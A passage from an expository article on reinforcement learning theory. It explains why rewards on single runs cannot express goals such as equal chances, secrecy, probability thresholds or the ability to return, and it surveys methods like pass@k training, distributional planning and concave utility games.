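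The machine's setting and the policy's own probability behave differently when policies are mixed. If the robot chooses at random between setting the machine to 0 and setting it to 1, half of the records show 0 and half show 1. Each record still scores 0, so the average is 0. If the robot instead mixes the policies "always Ann" and "always Bob", the new policy chooses each person with probability ½. A score based on the policy's own probability changes from 0 to ½, although the mixture is made up of the same runs as before.

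Random events in the environment help only if the record also shows how the robot uses them. In the earlier example, where it rains on half of all days, a robot could give the parcel to Ann in rain and to Bob in sunshine. The record "rain, Ann" does not show who would have got the parcel in sunshine. But if the robot has to announce its rule before it sees the weather, the record contains the whole lottery. The designer can then reward the robot for announcing a fair rule and following it. Machina's mother could do the same by telling the children before the toss which side of the coin belongs to whom. Since the record would include the toss, she could also value one fair toss without valuing a second.

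### How much redescription to allow

If anything about a lottery can be part of its outcome, independence may no longer rule anything out. Suppose the machine's owner likes setting 0.37 best, for no reason, and values each setting q at J(q). The designer can give the score J(q) to both "Ann wins at setting q" and "Bob wins at setting q". The expected score is then J(q), so expected utility can represent this ranking of settings, or any other ranking that can be expressed in numbers. Independence still constrains how the owner ranks random choices between settings, but the outcomes could be redescribed again to include those choices.

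Broome counts two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Unfairness to Bob passes this test, so the mother's preference is acceptable. A setting of 0.37 instead of 0.36 does not pass merely because someone likes the number. This restriction gives the independence axiom content again, but only by relying on a judgement about what is worth caring about. Two people who disagree about whether a lottery is fairer than an outright gift will also disagree about whether Diamond's preference violates the axiom.

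A designer faces a firmer restriction, because a reward can depend only on what the record contains. Broome's test might allow us to distinguish a parcel that Ann won by a private fair toss from one that the robot always intended for her. If both leave the same record, the reward must be the same, however good the reason for distinguishing them.

Redescription also creates impossible combinations. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in its standard form compares all distributions over outcomes, including one in which Ann is certain to win a fair lottery. Mongin and Pivato mention a similar obstacle to redefining outcomes in social choice, where the theorems need a wide range of options. The obstacle disappears within a single environment, because the theorem also holds when only realisable distributions are compared, and in all of these the machine follows its setting. The preferences then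 determine only the average of the values of Ann winning and Bob winning at a setting of ½.

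## Properties of the policy itself

An owner who cares about overall chances judges a policy by more than the events of any one run. So does a designer who wants a robot that would behave well behind a closed door, reaches its target at least half the time, reveals no secrets, or can always get back to where it started. Each group of these requirements is hard to express as a reward on histories for a different reason.

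| Requirement | What decides whether a policy meets it | Difficulty for a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behave well behind a door that stays closed | Choices after histories that never occur | P^π does not depend on these choices |
| Reach the target with probability at least ½ | P^π | The requirement is not an average over runs |
| Reveal nothing about a secret | P^π | The requirement is not an average over runs |
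| Always be able to return to the start | P^π and the environment's rule for the next state | A reward that works in one environment can fail in another |

### Behaviour that no run reaches

The probability of a trajectory is a product that contains the factor π(a | h) for each history h along the way. If h never occurs, every trajectory through it already has probability 0, so changing π there has no effect. For histories that do occur, the distribution reveals the policy:

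π(a | h) = P(h followed by a) / P(h)

The trajectory distribution P^π therefore determines the policy, except after histories with probability 0. Entropy bonuses depend on the agent's action probabilities only in states that it visits, so the trajectory distribution determines them too, as Subramani and colleagues show.

Rankings based on expected returns cannot distinguish policies that differ only in states they never reach. In the proof of their Proposition 3.9, Subramani and colleagues use an environment with two states. In the first, action A stays put and action B leads to the second state, where actions C and D both stay put. Two policies always choose A in the first state, but one would choose C in the second and the other D. Both produce the same endless run of A's, so they tie under every such ranking, however many reward functions it uses. For stationary policies, these rankings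 can express anything that depends on the trajectory distribution, including variance and entropy, so allowing nonlinear objectives does not distinguish the two policies either.

Abel and colleagues call their version of this example the steady-state case. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a preference violates none of their five axioms, only their assumption that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the distributions they produce. The axioms apply to preferences between distributions, and the policies here produce the same distribution.

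Bowling and colleagues see the example as a reason not to define goals by behaviour. If a goal is a list of the right actions, achieving it takes no more intelligence than following the list. Someone may also care about the closed room because the door could be open one day. That concern is about a different environment, in which the robot sometimes enters the room, and an ordinary reward can express it there. A change of environment fails to capture the goal only if the person cares about the rule even when the door is certain to stay closed.

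A reward can also influence which rule a policy learns, even when expected return doesn't rank one rule above another. Many learning algorithms optimize the action in every state, whether or not the best policy goes there. If pressing a red button in the closed room gives a reward of −1 and pressing a green one gives 0, such an algorithm will learn to press green. But expected return from the start is the same for both rules, so later training could replace green with red without lowering it.

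### Random errors

The tie disappears if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the parcel robot can give the parcel to Ann, give it to Bob or open the door, and behind the door can press a green or a red button. Suppose also that it picks an action uniformly at random in 3% of its choices. A robot whose rule is never to open the door now opens it 1% of the time. Once behind the door, it presses red with probability 0.015 if its rule is to press green, and 0.985 if its rule is to press red.

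With a reward of −1 for pressing red, the expected returns are −0.00015 for the green rule and −0.00985 for the red rule, which ranks them correctly. A reward of +1 for pressing green would also rank these two policies correctly, but it would encourage the robot to open the door on purpose.

The gap shrinks with the error rate. If the error rate is 0.03% instead of 3%, the gap falls from 0.0097 to about 0.0001, and the robot sees the inside of the room about once in 10,000 runs. If reaching a room takes several mistakes in a row, the gap is even smaller.

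Errors also don't make every goal of this kind linear. Suppose the designer wants to rank policies only by the rule behind the door, no matter how often they open it. The objective is then

P(door and green) / P(door),

which is a ratio of two averages. Two policies with the same rule have to tie even if one opens the door far more often. For a reward, this means that the average score inside the room must equal the score outside it under every rule, which is possible only if green and red have the same score. The reward is then constant. So a reward can compare rules among policies that open the door equally often, but it cannot produce the full ranking.

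Abel and colleagues tested an environment where slips have a similar effect. In a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, 35% of moves go sideways at random. The two acceptable policies are extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire aims in a safe direction and relies on slips to make progress. Slips can carry the agent into cells it did not aim for, so the policy's rules for those cells affect the expected return. On average over 50 runs, a standard algorithm quickly learned one of the two policies when given a reward the team had computed from them. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to policies that matched slightly less well.

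### Probability thresholds

The objective "reach the target with probability at least one half" depends only on the trajectory distribution. In the parcel example, it requires Ann's chance q to be at least ½, which, as noted earlier, no reward can express (Proposition 3.8 of Subramani and colleagues). A reward would have to give the same value to "always Ann" and a fair toss, and still rank both above "always Bob".

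The rule violates the independence axiom. "Always Ann" and the fair toss are equally good, but replacing each with "always Bob" half the time reduces Ann's chance to ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second, and only the first still meets the requirement. Continuity holds even though the rule has a sudden jump. There are only two levels of value, so any option ranked between two others ties with one of them, and setting the mixing probability p to 0 or 1 gives the necessary mixture.

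For a single threshold, this failure often does little harm. A designer can reward the robot for reaching the target, find the policy with the highest probability of success, and check whether that probability is at least ½. If it isn't, no policy meets the requirement. This method fails when meeting one threshold makes another harder to meet. Suppose Ann and Bob must each have at least a 0.4 chance of getting the parcel. Only values of q from 0.4 to 0.6 meet both requirements, and any reward that makes one of those values optimal makes every value optimal.

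Skalse and Abate study an objective that ranks policies by how many such thresholds they meet. They conclude that no Markov reward can express it if some policies meet at least one of the thresholds and others miss it. (A limit on one expected total while the agent maximises another, as in the constrained problems discussed earlier, also contains a threshold.) They suggest smoothing each threshold c into an S-shaped curve,

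1 / (1 + exp(−α(J − c))),

where J is the expected total and a larger α makes the curve steeper. With one threshold, the curve is strictly increasing, so an ordinary reward for J now produces the same ranking, although chances of 0.6 and 0.9 no longer tie. With two thresholds the problem remains. For Ann and Bob with α = 20, the fair toss scores 1.76 and either outright gift scores 1.00, so a mixture still beats both of its components.

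Repeating a choice within one run can reveal its probability. Subramani and colleagues describe an environment with one state and three actions, in which a stationary policy is certain to satisfy "eventually A, eventually B and eventually C" if it gives all three actions a positive probability, and certain to fail otherwise. A function that scores individual endless runs can therefore express a requirement on the policy's probabilities. It can also express "choose A with probability at least ½" by assigning 1 to a run if A makes up at least half of it in the long term, and 0 otherwise.

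This depends on the policies being stationary. An agent could toss a coin at the start and then choose A forever or B forever. At every step its overall chance of choosing A is ½, which meets the threshold, but only half of its runs get a score of 1.

### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose a robot sees a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then presses a red or a blue button in public. If the bit is 1 and the robot presses red, an observer may learn the whole secret or nothing, depending on what the robot would have done if the bit had been 0. The record of this run does not include that.

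*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the general term *hyperproperty* for such requirements. A trace is the record of one execution, and a *trace property* is a set of traces, such as all those without a collision. A system has the property if all of its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all of the system's traces together. The paper's examples are secure information flow and service level agreements, which might limit the average response time over all runs.

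Removing possible behaviour from a system cannot break a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* warns that refining a design in this way can make a secure system insecure. For example, if a robot might press either a red or a blue button whether a secret is 0 or 1, there are four possible records. If its designer removes "0, red" and "1, blue", the button reveals the secret. Both remaining records were possible in the secure version, so checking records individually cannot detect the change.

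Logics for hyperproperties therefore have to refer to several runs at once. Standard temporal logics refer to only one run at a time, so Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, present two logics that can relate several, HyperLTL and HyperCTL*. These logics can express, for example, the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. The researchers also give an algorithm for checking such statements and built a prototype checker for part of HyperLTL.

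A list of possible runs leaves out how likely each one is, which matters when the agent acts at random. The table applies three definitions of secrecy to four policies.

| Policy | Chance of red if the bit is 0, and if it is 1 | All runs show the same colour | Each colour used is possible with either bit | Same chances with either bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 1 and 1 | yes | yes | yes |
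| Fair coin | ½ and ½ | no | yes | yes |
| Usually signal the bit | 0.99 and 0.01 | no | yes | no |
| Always signal the bit | 0 and 1 | no | no | no |

The definition that requires the same colour in every run rejects the fair coin, even though the coin reveals nothing about the bit. The definition that considers only what is possible accepts a robot whose button identifies the bit 99% of the time. The definition that compares probabilities classifies all four cases correctly.

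No reward on histories can express any of the three properties, because the resulting objective is linear, and a linear objective that gives two policies the same value must give their mixture that value too. The fair coin is an even mixture of "always red" and "always blue", which both pass the first test, but the coin fails it. The coin is also an even mixture of the two policies that always signal the bit, one using red for 1 and the other using red for 0. Both of those policies fail the other two tests, but the coin passes them.

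The problem remains even if the designer compares only deterministic policies. As in the earlier example with parcels and rain, an even mixture of the two safe policies, which ignore the bit, gives the same trajectory distribution as an even mixture of the two leaky policies, which signal it. No reward can therefore rank both safe policies above both leaky ones.

A reward for pressing red is enough if the designer wants only a policy that reveals nothing, but that policy may be useless for the robot's actual job. Suppose the job is to press red when the bit is 1 and blue when it is 0, and the designer allows the probability of pressing red to differ by at most 0.2 between the two cases. The robot can then succeed at most 60% of the time, for example by pressing red with probability 0.6 when the bit is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0. Every deterministic policy within the limit ignores the bit and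 succeeds half the time. Since every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, no reward can make the policies that reach 60% the only optimal ones.

*HypRL* (2025) studies how to learn control policies for hyperproperties. Training for them requires more than a fixed score for each run. For example, one can score several independent runs together.

### What the agent could do

"You should always be able to return to the start" requires that the agent can go back, not that it does. Skalse and Abate call this a *modal* task, after the distinction in philosophy between what is the case and what could or must be. For example, "nothing can travel faster than light" is a stronger claim than "nothing travels faster than light" because it is about what is possible, not only what happens.

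A modal reward is a function R◇(s, a, T) of the state, the action and the environment's rule T for the next state. For example, the agent might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot get back to the start. The penalty depends on T because T determines which states have a way back. A modal reward is *vacuous* if a single ordinary reward, which does not depend on T, ranks policies the same way as the modal reward under every possible T.

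Their Theorem 3 shows that for any modal reward and any particular environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies in the same way. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward is vacuous. The first part holds because T is fixed in a known environment, so R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, T) is an ordinary reward. The second part follows directly from the definition of "vacuous".

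In a fixed, known environment, rewards can express modal goals without memory, and the objective is linear in the trajectory distribution.

The second part is true by definition, so an example is needed to show that it applies to a natural task. Suppose an agent can go from the start to an east room or a west room, and in either room it can wait or try the door back. In one environment only the east door opens, and in another only the west door does. The policies "go east and wait forever" and "go west and wait forever" each produce the same trajectory in both environments, so any given reward gives each policy the same return in both. Yet the first policy should rank above the second where the east door opens and below it where the west door opens.

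This argument also rules out rewards with unlimited memory, since an agent that never tries the door leaves no record of whether it would open. The obstacle is missing information rather than nonlinearity. If the state included a reliable map of the environment, a single reward could rank the policies correctly in both cases.

Non-modal tasks can also fail to carry over between environments. Abel and colleagues prove that even a task that is just a set of acceptable policies can be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward expressing it in all of them. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a common reward, if one exists, for any finite list of environments with the same states and actions.

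Skalse and Abate argue that a separate reward for each environment is not good enough, because the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, and the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has fully described. This objection is weaker for a small, known environment, where a program can compile the list by starting from the start state and repeatedly adding every state with an action that might lead to a state already on it. The designer still has to decide what counts as being able to return, because this search includes a state even if the chance of getting back is one in a million. The search is not feasible in a large or unknown environment.

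They also explain why someone would want a modal task. An agent that trains in a simulator and then works in the real world may be safer if it avoids both unsafe states and *risky* ones, from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state. This gives it a margin for error if the simulator underestimates some danger.

When the environment allows the agent to return, whether it would do so if someone asked depends on its policy. If nobody ever asks, the agent never reaches the state in which it would respond, so no reward can rank policies by what they would do there, even in a known environment.

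For unknown environments, Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent, while learning what to do, separately estimates how well it could perform each of several side tasks from each state. Its main reward depends on those estimates. To make the agent avoid risky states, the side task could be to reach an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7. If moves are reliable and the run ends at the unsafe state, the side task has a value of 1 from a state one step away, 0.7 from two steps away and 0.24 from five. Subtracting this value from the ordinary reward discourages the agent from going near unsafe states.

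One proposal for rewarding the ability to return is to multiply the ordinary reward by a factor that is 0 where the agent cannot get back and rises towards 1 where it easily can. This works if ordinary rewards are positive. But if each step has a reward of -1, the factor raises that reward to 0 where the agent cannot get back, which gives the agent a reason to go there.

Skalse and Abate expect the method to find the best policy in small environments if the agent keeps exploring, but they did not implement or test it. They worry that an agent that mostly does what currently looks best will neglect the places it needs to visit to improve its side estimates. When the task is to always be able to return, those places include the traps. As an alternative, they point to a 2020 method by Wang and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to check statements in a probabilistic temporal logic,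 such as that the agent can reach one state from another with a given probability. The main reward could then depend on which of those statements are true.

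## Methods that use more than the record of one run

The linearity result assumes that a reward with memory scores one run at a time, that the state summarises only that run's history, and that the reward stays the same while the policy changes. Dropping any one of these assumptions lets an agent optimise objectives such as variance, entropy or equal chances.

### Scoring several runs together

Suppose an agent follows the same policy in two statistically independent runs, with returns G and G′. The returns have the same distribution, and the average of their product is (E[G])². Therefore

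½E[(G − G′)²] = ½(E[G²] − 2(E[G])² + E[G²]) = E[G²] − (E[G])² = Var(G).

If the return is 1 or 2 with equal chance, two independent runs are equally likely to give the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), whose squared differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Half the average of these squared differences is ¼, the variance of the return. So a fixed score for pairs of runs can express the variance, although no score for single runs can.

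Any polynomial of degree k in the trajectory probabilities is the average of a score for k independent runs, so it is linear in the distribution of k runs. This is because the product P(τ₁)P(τ₂)…P(τₖ) is the probability that k independent runs produce these trajectories in this order, and the polynomial is a weighted sum of such products. Terms of lower degree depend on only some of the runs. This construction drops the assumption that a reward scores one run at a time.

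In the parcel problem, a designer can run the robot twice and give a reward of 1 if the parcels go to different people. The expected reward is 2q(1−q), which is highest at q = ½ and falls to 0 at q = 0 and q = 1. With a single parcel per run, entropy and equality of chances both increase with q(1−q), so this reward ranks policies correctly for both. An owner who wants low variance can use a reward of −1 instead.

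The two runs must share a policy. If one robot always delivered to Ann and another always delivered to Bob, they would earn the payment every time without randomizing. The second run must also have no access to the first. A robot that remembers the first delivery can give the next parcel to the other person. The two deliveries then form one longer run, and the payment rewards giving Ann and Bob the same number of parcels rather than an equal chance at each one.

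The construction is also consistent with the independence axiom. A fair toss is an even mixture of "always Ann" and "always Bob" for single runs, but not for pairs of runs. An even mixture of two deliveries to Ann and two to Bob always gives both parcels to one person, while two separate tosses do so only half the time. A score for pairs can therefore rank the fair toss above both "always Ann" and "always Bob".

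No fixed number of runs can exactly express the value of an objective that is not a polynomial. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), Walder and Karkhanis cite a 1950 theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov, which states that if each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, a function of p has an unbiased estimate exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most n. Entropy is not a polynomial, but scores computed from more runs approximate it better, as with the pooled visits discussed earlier.

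Training for a polynomial objective also takes more than one run. For variance, the program has to estimate the square of the mean return. Squaring a single return gives the wrong answer on average. In the example with returns of 1 and 2, the squared mean is 2.25, but the average square is 2.5. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that an unbiased estimate of the corresponding gradient needs two separate sets of trajectories. These are easy to collect when the program can run the policy without limit.

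### The chance that one of k answers is right

Language models provide the most active application of this idea. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that people often ask a model the same question several times and look for an answer that works. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is right is

1 − (1−p)ᵏ,

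a polynomial of degree k that researchers call pass@k. For a single question it always rises with p, so it ranks models as the ordinary success rate does. The rankings can differ once there are several questions.

| Success rates on two questions | Average for k = 1 | Average for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first model is an even mixture of the other two. At k = 2 it scores higher than either, so no reward for single answers can produce this ranking.

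Walder and Karkhanis train for pass@k by sampling n answers to a question and rewarding each answer by the fraction of groups of k that succeed only because of it. With n = 4 and k = 2, there are six pairs. If only one answer is right, three pairs depend on it, so its reward is 3/6. If two are right, each gets 2/6, and if all four are right, each gets 0. Wrong answers always get 0. A right answer's reward therefore depends on the other answers, so no reward defined on single histories can reproduce it.

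They tested the method on small open models, with 16 samples per question and three training runs for each setting. After ordinary training, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 solved 22.2% of held-out mathematics problems on one try and 37.1% within eight tries. Training for k = 8 lowered the first figure to 20.7% and raised the second to 42.6%.

On a set of harder visual puzzles, training for k = 8 improved both first-try success and success over several tries. It raised the first-try success rate on held-out puzzles to 27%, while ordinary training raised it to 2%. Since ordinary training targets first-try success directly, the difference must come from how the model learns. Walder and Karkhanis attribute it to better exploration. The model trained for k = 8 solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 12% under ordinary training. Starting with k = 8 and switching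 to k = 1 partway through also improved results over several tries without lowering first-try accuracy.

Training on pass@k with a large k can give little weight to questions that the model usually gets right. *RSPO* (2025) notes that a model with a success rate of 0.5 has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing all ten attempts, so raising that rate further hardly affects pass@10. The derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate p is k(1−p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 8, this gives a question with a success rate of 0.1 a weight of 3.8 and one with a success rate of 0.9 a weight below a millionth. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how this emphasis on hard questions can lower first-try accuracy.

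*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the logarithm of the success rate, whose derivative is 1/p. The weights for success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 are then 10 and 1.1, so easy questions still count. The logarithm is not a polynomial, but it is an infinite sum of polynomials:

log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …].

Each power (1−p)ᵏ is the probability that k answers are all wrong. The method samples N answers and averages the updates from the right ones, whereas ordinary training divides the same sum by N. On average, this change optimises exactly the first N terms of the series. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise in the estimates. For a question with a success rate of 0.01, the weight is 1 with one sample and about 15 with 16 samples, and it approaches 100 as N grows. The method used repeated attempts up to 20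 times more efficiently than GRPO, a standard training algorithm for language models, when a perfect checker picked out the right answers.

When answers in a group receive graded scores rather than just pass or fail, the usual objective is the expected best score among k answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces this objective to earlier work on agents that could reset a simulator and try again. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate its effect with an agent that aims at a point on a line and lands at a random point near it. The reward increases with position up to 1 and is zero beyond that. With a larger k, the agent aims closer to 1, because only the best landing counts.

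*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of answers by multiplying their average correctness by the diversity of their reasoning strategies. Another language model sorts the answers into groups to measure diversity. A wrong answer can receive credit if it uses a strategy that the others don't. Orney and colleagues note that one could also give each answer the average score of the sets that contain it. This average would look like an ordinary reward, but it depends on the policy that generates the rest of the set, so it has the same problem as an entropy bonus. Their method raised pass@k by up to 20% on mathematics tests.

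Related methods differ in how they assign credit within a set. *SetPO* (2026) rewards each answer for the diversity the set would lose without it, while *SPIRAL* (2026) gives all answers in a set the same reward and uses no separate measure of diversity.

### Making the distribution the state

A designer who knows how the environment works can plan directly with the distribution over runs instead of sampling several runs. Suppose an owner wants Ann and Bob to have equal chances of getting a parcel, but the environment sometimes gives it to Ann before the robot can act. If this happens with probability 0.7, the robot should always give Bob the parcel when it still has it. If the probability is 0.2, the robot should give Ann the parcel with probability 0.375 when it still has it, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The robot's history is the same in both cases, so the right choice depends on the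 probability of an event that did not happen in this run.

Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, turn this kind of problem into an ordinary planning problem on a larger scale:

- The state is a distribution F, which gives the probability of every combination of environment state and total reward so far.
- The action is a complete decision rule π, which gives the action probabilities for each combination.
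- The current distribution and the decision rule determine the next distribution, T^π(F), with certainty.
- The only reward comes at the end and equals H(F), where H is the objective.

The controller works backwards from the last step N:

J_N(F) = H(F)

J_n(F) = max over π of J_{n+1}(T^π(F)).

Bäuerle and colleagues prove that this recursion finds the best value for any continuous objective of this kind in a finite problem with a fixed number of steps. If the objective depends on entire trajectories, F can be a distribution over histories, and any function of the final trajectory distribution becomes a reward at the end.

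This construction does not assume that the state summarises one run. In the basic parcel problem, the controller chooses q as its action, and its reward can be the entropy at q. This resembles the lottery machine, whose setting appeared in the record. The objective is linear in the probabilities of the controller's choices but need not be linear in the probabilities of the robot's trajectories.

Because the distribution changes predictably, the controller can compute the whole sequence of decision rules in advance, so the robot doesn't have to observe the distribution while it works. To follow the rules, the robot needs only the time, the current state and the total reward so far. For objectives that depend on entire trajectories, it may need its whole history.

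The same mathematics appears in *mean-field control*, which studies large populations of similar agents. If thousands of robots follow the same rule, the fraction in each state is close to the probability that one robot is there, so a controller can observe the distribution by counting. The standard continuous-time model is a McKean–Vlasov equation, in which each agent's motion can depend on the distribution of all agents. Pham and Wei (2016), in *Dynamic programming for optimal control of stochastic McKean-Vlasov dynamics*, prove that planning backwards over distributions is valid for these equations and apply the result to risk in a network of banks. Their model includes random shocks that affect every agent at once, so the distribution changes randomly.

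*Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a corresponding recursion for learning agents. In both settings, each agent's best action can depend on its own state and the population distribution.

The drawback of this approach is the size of the new state space. A problem with ten states has infinitely many distributions over them. If a program stores only those whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 92,378, and with multiples of 0.01 there are about 4 trillion. A distribution over histories is much larger, since ten presses of two buttons produce 1,024 histories, each with its own probability. If the original state is continuous, such as a position or a price, the problem has infinitely many dimensions, as *Existence of optimal feedback controls for McKean-Vlasov SDEs* (2023) points out. The actions also become larger, because each one specifies what to do in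 every state.

In *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Carmona and Laurière (2026) describe algorithms that put a grid over the possible distributions and methods that adjust a policy directly. Even small problems can need a lot of training. In *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control* (2026), a population on a ring of ten states had to match a target distribution. Each agent could only stay or move one place in either direction, and its moves never failed. The researchers trained the policy for 100,000 episodes and tested it on runs of five steps.

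### Changing the reward during training

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can also optimise nonlinear objectives if the reward changes as the policy does. The training program repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the distribution that the current policy produces.
2. Calculate the gradient of the objective at that distribution.
3. Use the gradient as a reward and improve the policy.

This drops the assumption that the reward stays fixed. The earlier examples of local scores showed that many other policies can score the same as the best policy under the gradient taken there, so stopping at one final reward is not enough. The program has to keep updating the reward or combine the policies it found along the way.

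Zahavy and colleagues study the second option for objectives that are concave in the occupancy measure. If the state contains the entire history, the occupancy measure determines the trajectory distribution, so the method also covers objectives on trajectories, but it needs much more computation. In one version, the program calculates the gradient at the average of all earlier policies' occupancy measures, finds the best policy with that gradient as the reward, and adds the policy's occupancy measure to the average. For entropy in the parcel problem, starting with "always Ann", this gives the following sequence.

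| Round | Recipient favoured by the reward | New policy | Average q | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | always Ann | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | always Bob | ½ | 0.69 |
| 3 | neither | always Ann | ⅔ | 0.64 |
| 4 | Bob | always Bob | ½ | 0.69 |
| 5 | neither | always Ann | 3/5 | 0.67 |

Every new policy is deterministic, and the latest one never settles down, but the average approaches the fair toss. To use the result, the robot picks one of the policies at random at the start of each run. (At q = 1 the gradient of entropy is infinite, so programs usually add a small constant to each probability.)

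Zahavy and colleagues explain why this works by describing a game between two programs. A concave curve lies below all of its tangents and touches each of them, so its height at any point is the lowest height of any tangent there. Each tangent is a linear objective, which an ordinary reward can express. The policy player chooses a policy to make the value as high as possible, and the cost player chooses a tangent to make it as low as possible. In their notation, the goal is to minimise a convex function f of the occupancy measure d, which is the same as solving

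min over d of max over λ of [λ·d − f*(λ)].

λ is the slope of a tangent, and f*(λ) determines its height. For a fixed λ, the policy player solves an ordinary problem with reward −λ.

In the parcel problem with J(q) = q(1−q), the tangent at b has the value b² + (1−2b)q. The tangent at b = ½ equals ¼ for every q, so a policy player that faced only this tangent could choose any q. But if it chose q = 0.9, the cost player could switch to the tangent at b = 0.9 and lower the value to 0.09. Only q = ½ guarantees a value of at least ¼ against every tangent.

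The mean-variance search chooses both the target b and the policy to raise the value, and it can stop at a local optimum. In the game for a concave objective, the two players instead have opposing objectives, and good strategies for both lead to the global optimum.

The guarantee uses each player's *average regret*, which is how much better it could have done per round with the best single choice in hindsight. The averaged policy's value differs from the optimum by at most the sum of the two average regrets. With standard learning methods, this sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

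The game also solves constrained problems. In the earlier example with two choices of L or R, no fixed penalty λ singled out the best mixture, ½LL + ½RR. A cost player can raise λ when the average policy violates the constraint and lower it when the average policy satisfies it with slack. The policy player then chooses LL or RL when λ is below ½ and RR when it is above, and the average policy gets closer to satisfying the constraint over time.

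These guarantees assume that the program can find good policies for each reward, which is difficult in a large, unknown environment. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* addresses this for environments whose transition rule depends on a limited number of known features. Its algorithm adds a bonus for poorly explored actions and improves the policy slightly in each round. If it collects new runs every time, the number of runs it needs grows as 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε, so halving the error takes 16 times as many runs. If it also reuses runs from earlier policies, the number grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. In that case, ε excludes an additional error that depends on which policies the algorithm can represent. The output is again a random choice among all the policies from training.

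### Finding a single policy

A program that changes the policy in small steps can instead end with a single policy that chooses at random. For entropy in the parcel problem, small steps move q towards ½, where the gradient favours neither recipient, so the policy stops changing.

Milosevic and Scherf argue in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that many popular algorithms already work this way. *Actor-critic* methods estimate how good each action is under the current policy and then change the policy a little, so replacing a fixed reward with the current gradient leaves the procedure unchanged. This replacement does not work directly with Q-learning, which estimates the value of always taking the best action from now on. That estimate assumes a fixed reward, and the policy Q-learning finds need not be best for the nonlinear objective.

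With neural networks, small steps guarantee at most a local optimum, even for ordinary rewards. Some nonlinear objectives have this problem even in tiny environments. If the parcel robot's owner wants low variance and training starts at q = ½, the gradient is zero and the robot stays at the worst policy. Starting at q = 0.51 leads to "always Ann", which is optimal.

Milosevic and Scherf test their approach in a five-by-five grid. The agent learns two policies that overlap as little as possible in the squares they visit, while their mixture stays close to the behaviour of a given policy. A version that measures the size of each learning step by how much it changes the visits, rather than by how much it changes the policy's parameters, found a solution close to the best one.

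*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does most of its training before anyone specifies an objective. The method uses a fixed dataset to learn a large family of policies, each of which maximises some reward plus an entropy bonus. Once given an objective, it searches the family for a policy that scores well, without further training. It returns a single stationary policy instead of a mixture.

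The method needs the entropy bonus because an earlier version without it could return only deterministic policies. With the bonus, the family can include any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Such a policy π is optimal when the reward for each action is log π(a | s), because a policy's expected reward plus its bonus then equals minus its KL divergence from π, summed over the steps. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, if training is exact, the family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best stationary one for any differentiable objective on occupancy measures. The theorem does not guarantee that the search will find it. In their experiments, the method solved nonlinear tasks that earlier versions could not, and it worked on larger standard benchmarks.

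## Whether goals ought to satisfy independence

Goals such as low variance, unpredictable delivery and equal chances violate independence, so a reward cannot express them. This is a loss to the designer only if the goals are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Decision Theory* notes that expected utility theory, which includes independence, is the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory has had serious critics since the 1950s, however.

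### The argument from consistent planning

The earlier coin example of independence assumes that a branch that did not occur gives no reason to choose one option over another in the branch that did. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's version of this assumption, that mixing two prizes with the same third prize should have no "contaminating" effect on how the two rank.

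In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned the idea into a theorem about decision trees, diagrams that branch at each choice and each chance event. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a summary that Hammond endorsed. Three of the premises are enough for independence:

- Same options, same results: if two trees put the same results within reach, the agent ends up with the same ones in both, whatever the order of choices and chance events.
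- Fresh start: at every point in a tree, the agent chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
- No exceptions: the agent's rule for choosing covers every finite tree.

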